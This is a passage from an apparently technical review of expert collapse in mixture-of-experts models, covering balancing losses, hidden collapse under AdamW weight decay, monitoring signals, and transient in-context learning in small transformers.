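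This probably overstates the revival. Zhang's training protocol assigns images to experts at random for the first 15 epochs, so the experts counted as dead on test images at epoch 10 were still receiving training data. After the random phase, the number of dead experts fell from eight at epoch 20 to four. Zhang also calls an expert dead when it handles under 1% of the test images, whereas an even split among 16 experts would give each about 6%. By epoch 50, the results list all 16 experts as active and seven as dead, so those seven apparently still handled some images.

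Zhang's runs on CIFAR-100, an easier set with 100 classes, give cleaner evidence. Without the random phase, the number of dead experts peaked at nine and reached zero by epoch 60 in one run and epoch 70 in another. Zhang credits the balancing loss, citing a separate study that removed one mechanism at a time. But the Tiny-ImageNet run has no counterpart without the loss, and Xu and colleagues found in their transformer experiment that suppressed experts can recover without such a loss. Increasing the weight of the loss also did not always help. In a pair of runs on CIFAR-10, raising it from 0.40 to 0.85 left two experts dead instead of none and reduced accuracy from 87.5% to 84.6%.

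The auxiliary loss failed more clearly in a video model. Sha (2026), in *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Routing in Visual Diffusion Transformers*, started from a pretrained video generator with about five billion parameters and gave each of its 30 layers two routed experts and one shared expert. In some layers, the router ended up sending nearly all tokens to one routed expert. Raising the loss coefficient from 0.01 to 0.08 changed the other routed expert's share by less than 0.05%. With a more complex router, about a third of the layers still became stuck, and a coefficient of 0.2 did not prevent it.

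Sha blames saturation, the same vanishing gradient that can freeze the router of a very wide network. This fits the factor $p_i$ in the derivative, since multiplying the coefficient by eight cannot make up for a probability that has fallen a hundredfold. The collapse may also have been worse than the reported shares suggest. In one layer, the less-used expert's share was 40.20% after 2,000 steps, 26.80% after 3,000 and 16.08% after 5,000. These shares are inversely proportional to the number of steps, as they would be if each were calculated over all steps so far and the expert received nothing after step 2,000.

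However, Sha had copied both routed experts from the same original network and frozen them, so starvation could not weaken them. Using both experts also offered little benefit on the task. The experiment is therefore evidence about routers that stop responding to a balancing loss, but it provides little evidence about how starvation damages an expert.

In *Robust Experts*, Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025) studied how collapse affects the favoured experts. They replaced parts of a ResNet, a standard image classifier, with MoE layers and trained it on CIFAR-100 images altered to cause mistakes. The switch loss did not prevent collapse, with or without the altered images. A loss based on entropy, which is highest when the average routing probabilities are equal, kept several experts active.

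Under the switch loss, a few experts became unusually resistant to attack. In three of the five model sizes tested, some experts used alone classified about 22% to 25% of the attacked images correctly. The best were 7.5 percentage points above the ordinary ResNet and also beat the full MoE model with its router. Pavlitska and colleagues suggest that these experts benefited from receiving most of the adversarial training. But models trained with the entropy loss were more robust as a whole in nearly all the configurations tested.

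### How the auxiliary loss can look satisfied while experts are dead

The switch loss multiplies each expert's share of tokens by its average probability, and the two can differ widely. For example, an expert can have a substantial probability on every token and still never be picked. Tao and colleagues show that the loss can then fall below its value for perfect balance.

Their smallest example has two experts, six tokens and one pick per token. On two tokens, the router gives the first expert a probability of 1. On the other four, it gives the first expert 0.4 and the second 0.6. The second expert therefore wins four tokens out of six, but the average probabilities are 0.6 for the first expert and 0.4 for the second. The loss is

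$$2\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{3}{5} + \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{5}\right) = \tfrac{14}{15} \approx 0.93$$

An even split can score no lower than 1, so the loss prefers this uneven one.

The discrepancy grows with the number of experts. With 64 experts, 32 could share the tokens evenly while the other 32 are dead, meaning they never receive any. For each token, the winning expert could have a probability just above 1/33, each dead expert just below 1/33, and the other 31 active experts almost zero. The dead experts would then receive no tokens, even though together they hold about 97% of the probability.

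Each active expert wins 1/32 of the tokens and has a probability of about 1/33 on those, so its average probability is $1/(32 \times 33) = 1/1056$. The dead experts contribute nothing to the sum because their share of tokens is zero. The loss is therefore

$$64 \times 32 \times \frac{1}{32} \times \frac{1}{1056} \approx 0.06$$

Half of the experts are unused, and the loss is about one-sixteenth of its value under perfect balance. With $A$ active experts out of $N$, the loss in the same construction is $N/\big(A(N-A+1)\big)$. With 16 active experts and 48 unused, it is 0.08. With a single active expert, it is exactly 1, the same as under perfect balance.

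These sets of scores are possible, but a real router may never produce them. Its scores all come from one small set of weights, and the gradient still pushes probability towards neglected experts, which may eventually receive tokens. Tao and colleagues therefore looked for the same mismatch in training. They used a 48-layer model with 64 experts per MoE layer and a coefficient of 0.05, and started a second run from its step-17,000 checkpoint with the coefficient reduced to 0.005.

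In the run with the larger coefficient, the balancing loss fell by 11.9% between the early and late measurements, but the busiest expert's load rose from 2.7 to 6.3 times the average. The prediction loss also worsened, from 2.47 to 2.52. Training still produced this worse result because the weighted balancing term fell by 0.28, which outweighed the 0.05 rise in prediction loss. In the second run, prediction loss improved from 2.47 to 2.36 and balance stayed stable.

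The experiment covers only one configuration, and the logs don't include the probabilities needed to confirm that the router had found something like the constructed example. They do show that the balancing loss can fall while balance gets worse, so developers have to count the tokens each expert receives to know whether any experts are dead.

### What balancing rules cannot tell the router

Even accurate token counts wouldn't show whether the tokens went to the right experts. The derivative of the auxiliary loss depends only on loads and router probabilities. If two experts have the same load and the same probability on a token, both get the same gradient from this loss, even if using one would have led to a much better prediction of the next word. The bias rules use even less information, since each expert has one bias for all tokens.

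The language-modelling loss doesn't fill this gap. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this loss measures only the result of the experts that ran, so training cannot compare them with the experts that the router left out. Balancing helps indirectly by sending tokens to experts that the router would otherwise ignore. The prediction loss can then correct those experts and their scores, but nothing directs this exploration towards the tokens where a change in routing would help most.

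Yoon and colleagues tested how much the choice of experts matters, using correct solutions that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had written for difficult mathematics problems. For each token, they reran the last MoE layer with 32 alternative sets of eight experts and compared the probability each set gave to the token that came next. The choice barely mattered on the 79% of tokens where the alternatives gave an average probability above 90%. On the hardest 7%, where the average was 50% or less, the router's set was the best of the 33 only 0.8% of the time, compared with 3% for a random choice. The best set raised the probability from 40.2% to 60.6%.

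Some of that 20-point gain comes from choosing the best of 33 attempts in hindsight, since the differences between them are partly luck. Yoon and colleagues therefore retrained only the last layer's router, using about 2,000 correct solutions, and tested the model on other mathematics competitions. It solved slightly more problems when allowed several attempts, which supports the claim that the router had not been selecting some useful combinations of experts.

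### Does balancing prevent specialisation?

Critics of balancing argue that experts are useful because they differ, and that forcing even use sends tokens to experts poorly suited to them. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) describes the risk that stronger balancing harms the main task when its gradients conflict with specialisation. Hou and Yurtsever found some support for this. For each of the three balancing rules, the strength that gave the best balance did not give the lowest perplexity. With the auxiliary loss, perplexity was lowest at a coefficient of 0.0001, where 16% of the experts were dead, but perplexity rose only mildly at higher coefficients. The auxiliary loss also made routing depend less on the subject of the text. Under the bias rules, the routing weights kept most of their subject preferences, even when the bias changed which experts were selected.

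Omi, Sen and Farhadi (2025), in *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers*, argue that even use makes experts redundant. If similar tokens go to many different experts, those experts all have to learn the same things. Their alternative does not ask for even loads. It pushes the columns of the router's weight matrix $R$, one for each expert, towards length 1 and right angles to one another:

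$$L_{\text{orth}} = \lVert R^{\top}R - I \rVert_1$$

This rule encourages the router to give similar tokens similar scores. In a model with 3.14 billion parameters and 32 experts per layer, perplexity was 8.304, compared with 8.517 with the conventional loss, and the model reached the conventional run's final loss with 36% fewer tokens. The experts' outputs were also less alike. Every expert remained in use, while a run without any balancing collapsed onto fewer experts. But an expert counted as in use if it received at least one of 77 million validation tokens, so even a nearly starved expert could qualify. The rule also never measures load, so it can't detect a neglected expert and raise its scores.

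The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025). In *Demons in the Detail*, they traced much of the harm to the batch used for counting tokens. Large training runs split each batch into micro-batches of a few sequences, often from a single subject, and usually compute the auxiliary loss within each one. For example, a model with two experts might send all code to one and all prose to the other. If the data is half code and half prose, the experts are used equally overall, but within a micro-batch of code, one expert receives every token and the loss is 2, its value for total collapse. If the load shares are computed over the whole batch instead, the loss is 1 and doesn't penalise the specialisation.

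Qiu and colleagues trained models both ways:

| Total parameters | Training tokens | Perplexity, small balancing batch | Perplexity, large balancing batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 400 billion | 7.347 (4 sequences) | 7.198 (512 sequences) |
| 15 billion | 400 billion | 5.778 (16 sequences) | 5.603 (512 sequences) |
| 43 billion | 120 billion | 5.862 (8 sequences) | 5.779 (128 sequences) |

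With the large batch, many experts clearly preferred particular subjects such as mathematics, whereas with the small one the experts barely differed. A further test separated the effect of the tokens' variety from that of their number. The researchers counted only as many tokens as a micro-batch holds, but drew them at random from the whole batch. Perplexity was 7.214, close to the 7.198 of the full count and well below the 7.383 of ordinary micro-batches, so variety was the main cause of the improvement.

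Switching from micro-batches to the whole batch after 10,000 of 100,000 steps gave a perplexity of 7.283, and switching after 50,000 gave 7.322. Neither run matched the one that used the whole batch from the start, which suggests that early routing choices are hard to undo. Switching from the whole batch to micro-batches halfway through lost nearly all the benefit.

Wang and colleagues attributed the bias rule's advantage to the absence of conflicting gradients, but the size of the balancing batch had a larger effect in Qiu and colleagues' tests. Increasing the batch from four sequences to 512 lowered the bias rule's perplexity from 8.521 to 8.080. With the same large batch, the auxiliary loss did slightly better, at 8.038, although the two models computed their routing scores differently.

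On this evidence, balancing harms specialisation mainly when it is very strong or applies to small, uniform batches. Balancing over large, varied batches still allows experts to specialise in common subjects such as code. It is less suited to experts with a rare purpose because, as Hou and Yurtsever object, some kinds of knowledge are needed more often than others, so they cannot all fill equal loads. In a layer with 64 experts and eight active, a fair share is one-eighth of all tokens. If a function is needed on 0.1% of tokens, those tokens can fill at most 0.8% of an expert's fair share. Under a rule that enforces even loads, more than 99% of the tokens that expert trains on will therefore be unrelated to the rare function.

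## Large training runs: experts that receive data but contribute little

Jin and colleagues published the most detailed evidence of hidden collapse in an online research post in August 2026. They trained MoE models of 60 and 180 billion parameters, with 768 experts per layer and eight active per token, and balanced the load with a bias on the router's scores. The 60-billion-parameter model, used for most of the experiments, has a dense first layer followed by 31 MoE layers with one shared expert each, and activates only about one billion parameters per token. They made this model sparser, narrower and deeper than most current designs so that the failure would be easier to see. Their results therefore show that the failure can happen, but not how common it is.

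### Collapse behind a normal loss curve

Jin and colleagues saw the weights of routed experts in the lower MoE layers shrink during a long training run, then reproduced this in a run of 90,000 steps on about 280 billion tokens. The weights fell to less than a tenth of their starting size, even though the loss and load figures looked normal. The first MoE layer was the worst affected, while the shared experts and the experts in higher layers kept a normal size.

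Masking all the routed experts in an affected layer barely changed the model's quality, even though no other routed expert in that layer could compensate. Each MoE layer holds nearly two billion parameters, so a large part of the model contributed almost nothing. Whatever the layer still contributed came from the shared expert. A small average change could still hide a larger one on rare inputs.

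*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model with 11 billion active parameters, had described a similar failure six months earlier. It reported that experts' outputs could vanish and their weights stagnate or shrink while the router's token counts stayed stable. The developers suspected two causes, balancing within micro-batches, which Qiu and colleagues had already shown to discourage specialisation, and the relative size of the shared and routed outputs. If eight routed experts each have a weight of one eighth and produce unrelated vectors of length 1, their weighted sum has a length of only about 0.35, compared with 1 for a shared expert of the same size. The developers recommend an explicit scaling factor to correct this, because they found that larger models learn the right proportion less reliably on their own.

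### How weight decay outpaces learning

The shrinkage comes from the way AdamW updates each weight $w$:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\varepsilon} + \lambda w\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m$ is a running average of the weight's gradient, and $v$ is a running average of the squared gradient. The first term in the brackets is the update from the data. Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ lets weights with small gradients take steps of normal size, and the constant $\varepsilon$, usually $10^{-8}$, only prevents division by zero. The second term is weight decay, with strength $\lambda$.

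Jin and colleagues found that gradients in the lower-layer experts became so small that $\sqrt{v}$ fell far below $\varepsilon$. If $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ are both $10^{-10}$, for example, the learning term is about 0.01, when it would be 1 without $\varepsilon$. Weight decay contains no $\varepsilon$, so it continues at full strength. It also acts on weights whose current gradient is zero, as Ahrac and colleagues point out, so an expert keeps shrinking even in batches where it receives no tokens.

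Over a long run, this adds up. At a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, each step removes 0.003% of a weight. After 90,000 steps without useful gradient, the remaining fraction is

$$(1 - 0.0003 \times 0.1)^{90{,}000} \approx e^{-2.7} \approx 0.067$$

or about 7%. This is only an illustration, because the actual runs used a cosine schedule, which gradually lowers the learning rate. If the rate fell from 0.0003 to zero, the total decay would be about half as large and 26% of the weight would remain. To reach a tenth by decay alone, the schedule would have to start at about 0.0005.

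The shrinkage compounds because these experts use SwiGLU, a common design that combines three matrices. If all three shrink to 7% of their size, the expert's output falls to about 0.03%. The gradient for each matrix is proportional to the product of the other two, so it falls to about 0.45%. AdamW normally compensates for a weaker gradient by dividing it by a smaller $\sqrt{v}$, but it can't once $\varepsilon$ dominates the denominator, so further shrinkage also weakens the updates that could restore the weights.

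Adam with L2 regularisation, an older form of the optimiser, makes the shrinkage much worse. It adds the decay term to the gradient before the division, so when the task gradient is negligible, Adam scales the decay up to a full-sized step. At a learning rate of 0.0003, a weight of 0.02 would reach zero in about 67 steps, whereas AdamW's decay would take about 23,000 steps to halve it. The video model in *VideoEditor-MoE* first used this older method, and the median output of its feed-forward experts fell to 0.5% of that of the neighbouring dense blocks. With AdamW, the figure was 97%. Jin and colleagues observed collapse even with AdamW, so separating decay from the gradient slows the shrinkage but does not always prevent it.

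### Larger weights without more influence

Jin and colleagues found that either lowering AdamW's $\varepsilon$ to $10^{-12}$ or using Muon kept the weights from collapsing. Muon normalises the update to a whole matrix instead of each weight separately. It also has an $\varepsilon$, but a whole matrix has a much larger norm than any one of its entries, so $\varepsilon$ has less effect on the update. They estimate that Muon's usual value of $10^{-7}$ corresponds to roughly $10^{-11}$ in AdamW for matrices of this shape. The two methods gave similar expert sizes.

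But downstream performance did not improve to match, and according to Hernanz, masking the experts in the Muon run still had little effect on the model. The small weights were therefore a symptom of the underlying problem, which was that the rest of the network did not rely on these experts.

A short calculation shows how an expert can keep large weights without learning anything. If a weight's gradient is pure noise, AdamW's steps form a random walk, and decay keeps pulling the weight back towards zero. The weight settles at a typical size of

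$$\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{2\lambda}} \cdot \frac{\sqrt{v}}{\sqrt{v}+\varepsilon}$$

With the same learning rate and decay as before and noise of size $10^{-10}$, the weight's size is about 0.0004 when $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-8}$ and 0.038 when $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-12}$. The second weight is a hundred times larger, although neither contains any information about the data. Noise may not explain all of the recovered size in the real runs.

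Muon can also fail to preserve the weights. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes preliminary runs that used Muon without rescaling its learning rate to AdamW's level. As a result, the effective weight decay on the matrices differed from that on other parameters by an order of magnitude. Experts began to collapse at around 450 billion tokens, and the collapse spread layer by layer through the first three MoE layers until training diverged. Rescaling the learning rate removed the mismatch.

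### The early window and a temporary second loss

Jin and colleagues argue that whether the rest of the network comes to rely on the lower experts is often settled within the first few thousand steps. Later layers can do the work of a weak early layer. Once they do, changing that layer's experts barely affects the loss, and the gradient that would have trained them disappears. On this account, the experts shrink later because they failed to establish a role early on.

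Their remedy is an extra loss during this period, which they call LM Loss as Auxiliary Loss (LLAL). They take the output of the first MoE layer, pass it directly to the model's final prediction step, and measure how well it predicts the next token. Training then minimises

$$L = L_{\text{final}} + \beta L_{\text{early}}$$

where $L_{\text{final}}$ is the ordinary loss, $L_{\text{early}}$ is the loss of the early prediction, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Later layers play no part in the early prediction, so they cannot reduce $L_{\text{early}}$. The lower layers have to learn something useful themselves, and later layers can then start to use it.

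In the 180-billion-parameter model, the extra loss was active for 4,000 of 135,000 steps, or about 3% of training. The experts did not collapse, and both the validation loss and the load balance improved. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose by 2.8 points, and the score on the harder MMLU-Pro rose by 4.8. Unlike with the change of $\varepsilon$, performance improved along with the weights. As the early-window account predicts, the benefit lasted through the remaining 131,000 steps, which used only the ordinary loss.

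The size of the gain is harder to interpret. The extra loss also trains the dense first layer, the attention steps and the shared expert, so some of the improvement may have come from them. Some may also be due to chance. Hernanz notes that Jin and colleagues' comparison of optimisers had one run per setting. If the same is true here, we don't know how much the scores would vary between runs that differ only in random seed. A single run is enough to prove that experts can collapse while the loss curve looks normal. Measuring how often that happens requires repeated runs, and identifying whether sparsity, depth or something else is responsible requires runs that vary one feature at a time.

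Evidence from other models only partly supports an early window. *Ban&Pick* (2025) cites results from two open models, OLMoE and OpenMoE, whose routers settled much earlier than their experts. That would fix an expert's supply of tokens before its abilities had matured. But Hernanz points out that routing in OLMoE's first layer settled much later than in the other layers, and the first MoE layer collapsed most severely in the 60-billion-parameter model. The Laguna collapse also began only after hundreds of billions of tokens. Excessive decay may have caused it regardless of what happened early in training, in which case an early remedy would not have prevented it.

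### Different failures in lower and upper layers

In a companion post on models with about 50 billion parameters and 512 experts per layer, Li and colleagues found that lower and upper layers tend to fail in opposite ways under AdamW. A few experts come to dominate the combined routing weight in upper layers, while the experts in lower layers do not become different enough from one another. They measured the gap between a token's highest raw score and the score of the eighth expert selected. When this gap is small, the router scores the selected experts almost equally, and they are nearly interchangeable with those that just missed selection. The researchers suggest that token vectors in the lower layers are still too similar to give the router a clear signal.

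*Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices* (2024), an earlier study of small models, also found more collapse in the early and late layers than in the middle. Its models had four experts per layer and, in this test, no balancing loss. The study measured uneven use, so it supports the idea that both ends of the network are vulnerable, but not that they fail in different ways. Some experts recovered after collapsing.

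The companion post's main subject is the router z-loss, which developers introduced to keep router scores from growing too large for accurate arithmetic. For each token, it is

$$L_z = \Big(\log \sum_i e^{z_i}\Big)^2$$

Developers often treat it as a balancing tool as well. Li and colleagues found that a large coefficient made the experts in the last layer collapse, though it happened to help the first layers.

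The z-loss cannot guarantee balance because it is zero whenever the exponentials of the scores sum to 1. With 512 experts, this happens if every score is about −6.24, so that the router has no preference. But the loss is also almost zero if one expert scores 0 and all the others score −20, which gives that one expert nearly all the routing weight.

The derivative of the z-loss with respect to a score $z_i$ is $2p_i \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, where $p_i$ is the softmax probability. The z-loss therefore lowers every score when the sum is above 1 and raises every score when it is below 1. The highest score changes fastest, so the differences between experts narrow in the first case and widen in the second. *DTop-p MoE* (2025), which studies a router that varies the number of active experts, reports narrowing. The z-loss made routing too flat for experts to specialise, so the researchers dropped it.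 The formula alone does not explain the collapse in the last layer, which must also depend on how the z-loss interacts with the other losses.

Several developers have had trouble with the lowest MoE layers in particular, and Hernanz collected examples from their technical reports. In Nemotron 3 Ultra, the busiest expert in the first MoE layer received 4.8 times its fair share early in training and about 12 times by 12 trillion tokens, while the median layer stayed near 1.2. The developers noticed this only while looking for the cause of a later divergence. Experts also collapsed in early runs of Trinity Large. Its developers made six changes at once in response, so nobody knows which of them helped.

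Some developers avoid learned routing in these layers. DeepSeekMoE and IQuest-Q1 have a dense first layer, and DeepSeek-V4 assigns tokens to experts in its first three MoE layers by a fixed rule based on the token's identity. A dense first layer does not fully solve the problem, since the 60-billion-parameter model had one and the collapse occurred in the next layer. A fixed rule ensures that experts receive tokens, but it does not make the rest of the network use their outputs.

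### Signals that can reveal a hidden collapse

Because loss and load can both look normal, some developers now monitor the experts themselves. The most complete published list comes from *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a model with 314 billion parameters and 384 routed experts per layer, eight of them active. Its developers track these signals in every layer:

| Signal | Usually healthy | Warning level | Likely problem |
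|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens of the least-used expert, relative to the median expert | Above 0.7 | Below 0.3 | Starvation |
| Smallest output matrix, relative to the median | Above 0.8 | Below 0.5 | Hidden collapse of some experts |
| Size of the routed output, relative to the shared output | Above 0.3 | Near 0 | Shared expert does nearly all the work |
| Highest cosine similarity between two experts' average outputs | Below 0.5 | Above 0.8 | Redundant experts |
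| Largest output value, relative to the typical value | Below about 10 | Above about 10 | Numerical instability |

The second signal would miss the kind of collapse that Jin and colleagues found, because if all the experts in a layer shrink together to a tenth of their size, the smallest is still about as large as the median. *Step 3.5 Flash* recommends a similar ratio, which has the same weakness. The third signal would detect the collapse, because the shared expert kept its normal size while the routed ones shrank. Comparing layers with one another would also detect it.

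None of these ratios directly measures whether the network uses an expert. The experts in the Muon run kept their weights, so their outputs might have looked normal even though masking them made little difference. Developers could run the masking test during training. For a model with 31 MoE layers, testing every layer would take 31 extra passes over a small validation set, which is little compute compared with the training run.

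An expert can also come to dominate its layer with little change in the training loss. In the last layers of *Step 3.5 Flash*, the outputs of one or two experts per layer grew rapidly while the median stayed stable and the loss hardly changed. The developers linked this to experts that had specialised in frequent word pairs, and to the Muon optimiser, which amplified updates that kept pointing in the same direction. Limiting the size of the weights only delayed the growth, but limiting the experts' internal activations stopped it. When one expert dominates a layer's output, the others have less influence even if their own weights have not changed.

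Token counts can also overstate how much text an expert processes, because some tokens contain no text. In the training of Laguna M.1, about 5% of the tokens were padding, which fills unused space in a batch. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* explains that the router processed these tokens, that the balancing loss included them, and that all the padding in a batch went to the same expert. In a layer with 384 experts and eight active, each expert's fair share is about 2.1% of tokens, so one expert could receive more than twice its share from padding alone.

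When monitoring does reveal a problem, developers can intervene mid-run. The earliest layers of Motif 3 were prone to uneven loads, and their routing occasionally collapsed despite a stronger balancing loss. Each time, the developers replaced the layer's router weights and biases with those of a stable neighbouring layer, and they saw no further collapses. However, experts with the same index in different layers have no particular relation, so the copied router would have sent many tokens to experts that had not trained on anything similar. *Motif 3* shows that the repairs restored balance, but not that the experts regained whatever functions they had before.

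Monitoring also has to continue to the end of training. In *Reversible Foundations*, Shravan (2026) describes a model with about 120 billion parameters and 460 experts per layer that he trained on a single eight-GPU machine. The last record of its load balance, at step 4,000, shows no dead experts, but the released model comes from step 5,161, so the balance over the final 22% of the steps is undocumented. The run would also be a poor test of whether neglected experts' weights shrink, because Shravan kept the original expert weights in compressed form and trained only small adapters on top of them. Weight decay would therefore return a neglected expert to its original function instead of shrinking it to nothing.

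### What checkpoints and released models reveal

Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, let outsiders look for changes the developers did not record. OLMoE has the most complete public set. A study from April 2026 appeared to find that the pressure for balance in its routers rose early in training and later relaxed. The study treated experts like roads that become less attractive as they fill up, and estimated a congestion coefficient for how strongly the routers avoided busy experts. The estimate rose from 14 to a peak between 36 and 39, then fell to 9. A similar analysis covered OpenMoE.

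*Congestion or Temperature?* (Mouzouni, 2026), the revised version of the study, withdraws both results. The original method divided the router's scores by their average absolute value. Adding the same constant to every score changes this average but does not affect routing. At step 25,000, adding 0.5 to all the scores moved the estimate from 31.5 to 76.0, although every token still went to the same experts. The apparent rise and fall mostly reflected changes in this constant.

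With a corrected method, Mouzouni found that OLMoE's load balance barely changed across 14 checkpoints, with MaxVio staying between 3.0 and 3.4. The average loads did become slightly more sensitive to the router's average scores up to step 25,000, and then gradually less so. There is currently no good evidence from either model that balance first rises and then relaxes.

These measurements cannot rule out that individual experts lost influence, because one expert could decline while another took its place, leaving MaxVio unchanged. The analysis also used only 673 tokens per checkpoint, so the fair share for each of OLMoE's 64 experts was about 84 tokens. The usual threshold for a dead expert, 1% of the fair share, is less than one token, so the sample is too small to distinguish a dead expert from one that handles rare text.

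Released models usually include only their final weights. Jin and colleagues inspected several and found collapsed layers in MiMo-v2.5-pro, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8-Max. Hidden collapse therefore also occurs outside their own unusually sparse design, and a model can be good enough to release despite it. In Kimi-K3, the balancing bias often overrides the router's first choice, and they found that it occasionally promoted experts the router had ranked below 400th.

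Final weights do not show whether a collapsed layer ever did useful work, and they may not come from a single continuous run. In Qwen3.8-Max, two large blocks of layers resemble each other, which suggests that the developers may have copied one block to extend the model. Released models are also a biased sample. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) examined five released models and found none with a router almost unaffected by its input, but they point out that such a model would probably perform too badly for anyone to release it. An audit of released models can therefore find hidden collapse that does little harm, but it misses the most damaging cases because companies do not release those models.

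Influence in released models can also be very uneven without any collapse. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing just three experts from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model severely worsened its predictions. Which experts seem idle also depends on whether the model is reading a prompt or writing an answer. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that prompts on unrelated subjects could activate almost the same experts in deeper layers while the model was reading them. Experts that were inactive then still mattered when the model wrote its answer, so an audit that counts only prompt tokens could wrongly classify them as dead.

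## Small models without routers: circuits that appear and later fade

A circuit in a dense transformer can lose influence if another circuit learns to produce the same outputs, although it cannot run short of tokens as an expert can. The best-documented case concerns in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without changing the weights. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, showed that this ability can disappear while the training loss is still falling, whereas researchers had mostly assumed that a model keeps it once acquired.

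### An ability that fades while the loss improves

Researchers trained small transformers to label images of handwritten characters. Each input contained eight labelled images followed by a ninth that the model had to label. Three of the eight came from the same class as the ninth, so the model could solve the task by finding a match and copying its label. Every class also kept the same label throughout training, so the model could also solve the task by memorising the labels in its weights, which is called in-weights learning.

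Two tests distinguished the methods. In the test of in-context learning, the prompt showed four images from each of two classes, followed by a ninth image for the model to label. The researchers assigned the labels 0 and 1 to the classes at random each time, so memorised labels didn't help and guessing would be right 50% of the time. In the test of in-weights learning, the images had their usual labels, but none of the first eight was from the same class as the ninth, so the prompt contained no label to copy.

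The standard model had 12 layers and learned 1,600 classes with 20 images each. Its accuracy on the in-context test rose and then declined, while its accuracy on the in-weights test rose slowly. An earlier study had trained an identical setup for 500,000 steps and stopped before the in-context peak, so the in-context ability had looked permanent. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps.

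Depth made no consistent difference. A model with 18 layers reached a lower peak than the one with 12, and the ability faded at a similar rate in both. The data mattered more. Adding classes or adding images to each class raised the peak, but extra classes slowed the decline while extra images per class made it steeper. With the total fixed at 256,000 images, 12,800 classes of 20 preserved the ability better than 1,600 classes of 160, perhaps because the model saw each class less often and took longer to memorise it.

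Uneven class frequencies, which are typical of natural language, could also delay the decline. When a class's frequency was inversely proportional to its rank, in-context learning peaked much later and its decline was shallow. When frequency fell with the square of the rank, in-context learning never emerged. Under this steeper skew, the most common class makes up about 61% of the data, compared with 13% under the milder one, so memorising a few labels is enough for most inputs.

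The most effective remedy was L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. At moderate strengths it stopped the decline for as long as the researchers trained, and in-weights learning began to fade instead. This suggests that the in-context circuit can solve the task with smaller weights. Penalising the attention weights alone did not help, but penalising the feed-forward layers or the image encoder did. Earlier work had found that feed-forward layers store memorised facts, so the penalty probably worked by weakening the competing in-weights circuit.

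Weight decay therefore helped preserve a useful module here, but it weakened the lower experts in Jin and colleagues' MoE models. Whether a module lasts depends on both how large its weights need to be and how much gradient it receives.

Wider models, which pass larger vectors between layers, also kept the ability longer. This is more likely because the extra room reduces interference between the two circuits than because width improves in-context learning itself. When Singh and colleagues trained further models on data that only one of the methods could solve, extra width consistently improved memorisation but not in-context learning.

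### The strategy that takes over

In a follow-up study, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues reproduced the effect in a two-layer transformer with attention heads but no feed-forward layers. Each prompt contained two labelled images and a query, drawn from 12,800 classes. The model was small enough for the researchers to trace what individual heads did.

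In the strategy that replaced in-context learning, the model memorised which label belonged to each class but could only output a label that appeared in the prompt. The researchers call this context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL). The fully trained model scored barely above chance when the correct label was missing from the prompt, but still found that label when the prompt attached it to the wrong image.

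The researchers swapped the labels of the two examples to see which strategy controlled the answers. In-context learning gives the swapped label, while CIWL gives the label from training. The model's answers first followed the labels in the prompt and later those from training. Both strategies were present from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences.

In-context learning and CIWL share much of their circuitry. In in-context learning, first-layer heads copy information about each image into the label that follows it. Second-layer heads then find the label whose image matches the query and copy it to the output. In CIWL, the first-layer heads attend to their own token, so a label carries information only about itself. The second-layer heads still copy a label to the output, but they match the query to the label its class had in training.

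Singh and colleagues confirmed this by swapping weights between checkpoints. When they put the final second-layer weights into checkpoints from after the initial learning phase, the model's behaviour hardly changed, even at checkpoints where in-context learning was dominant. When they fixed the first layer at one checkpoint's weights, the model kept the strategy it had used at that checkpoint. Training had overwritten the first-layer heads, while the second-layer heads kept their function and became part of a different strategy. Masking the second-layer heads would presumably damage the model at either stage, so that test alone would not show that the original ability had gone.

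The shared layer also helps explain why in-context learning appears at all if training eventually discards it. On data that only in-context learning could solve, a new model learned very slowly, but it learned quickly when the researchers gave it the second layer of a fully trained model. That layer might have retained something from an earlier in-context phase, so they repeated the test with second layers from a model that had only trained on CIWL. Layers taken between about 10 million and 32 million training sequences worked, while earlier and later ones did not. Once a model had fully learned CIWL, in-context learning did not emerge even on data that allowed both.

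So CIWL helps in-context learning to form, because it needs the same second-layer heads, and later displaces it, because it needs the first layer for something else. A minimal mathematical model captures both effects with four vectors. Two of them, $b$ and $c$, stand for the shared parts, $a$ for the part that only in-context learning uses, and $d$ for the part that only CIWL uses. Training adjusts them towards target values, marked with asterisks, by minimising

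$$\mathcal{L} = \big(\lVert a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \mu\big)\,\lVert d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2$$

The symbol $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next, so a strategy works only if all three of its vectors are right. The loss multiplies the errors of the two strategies, so improving either one lowers it. The constant $\mu$ gives in-context learning a small permanent error, and the last term penalises the model for keeping both $a$ and $d$.

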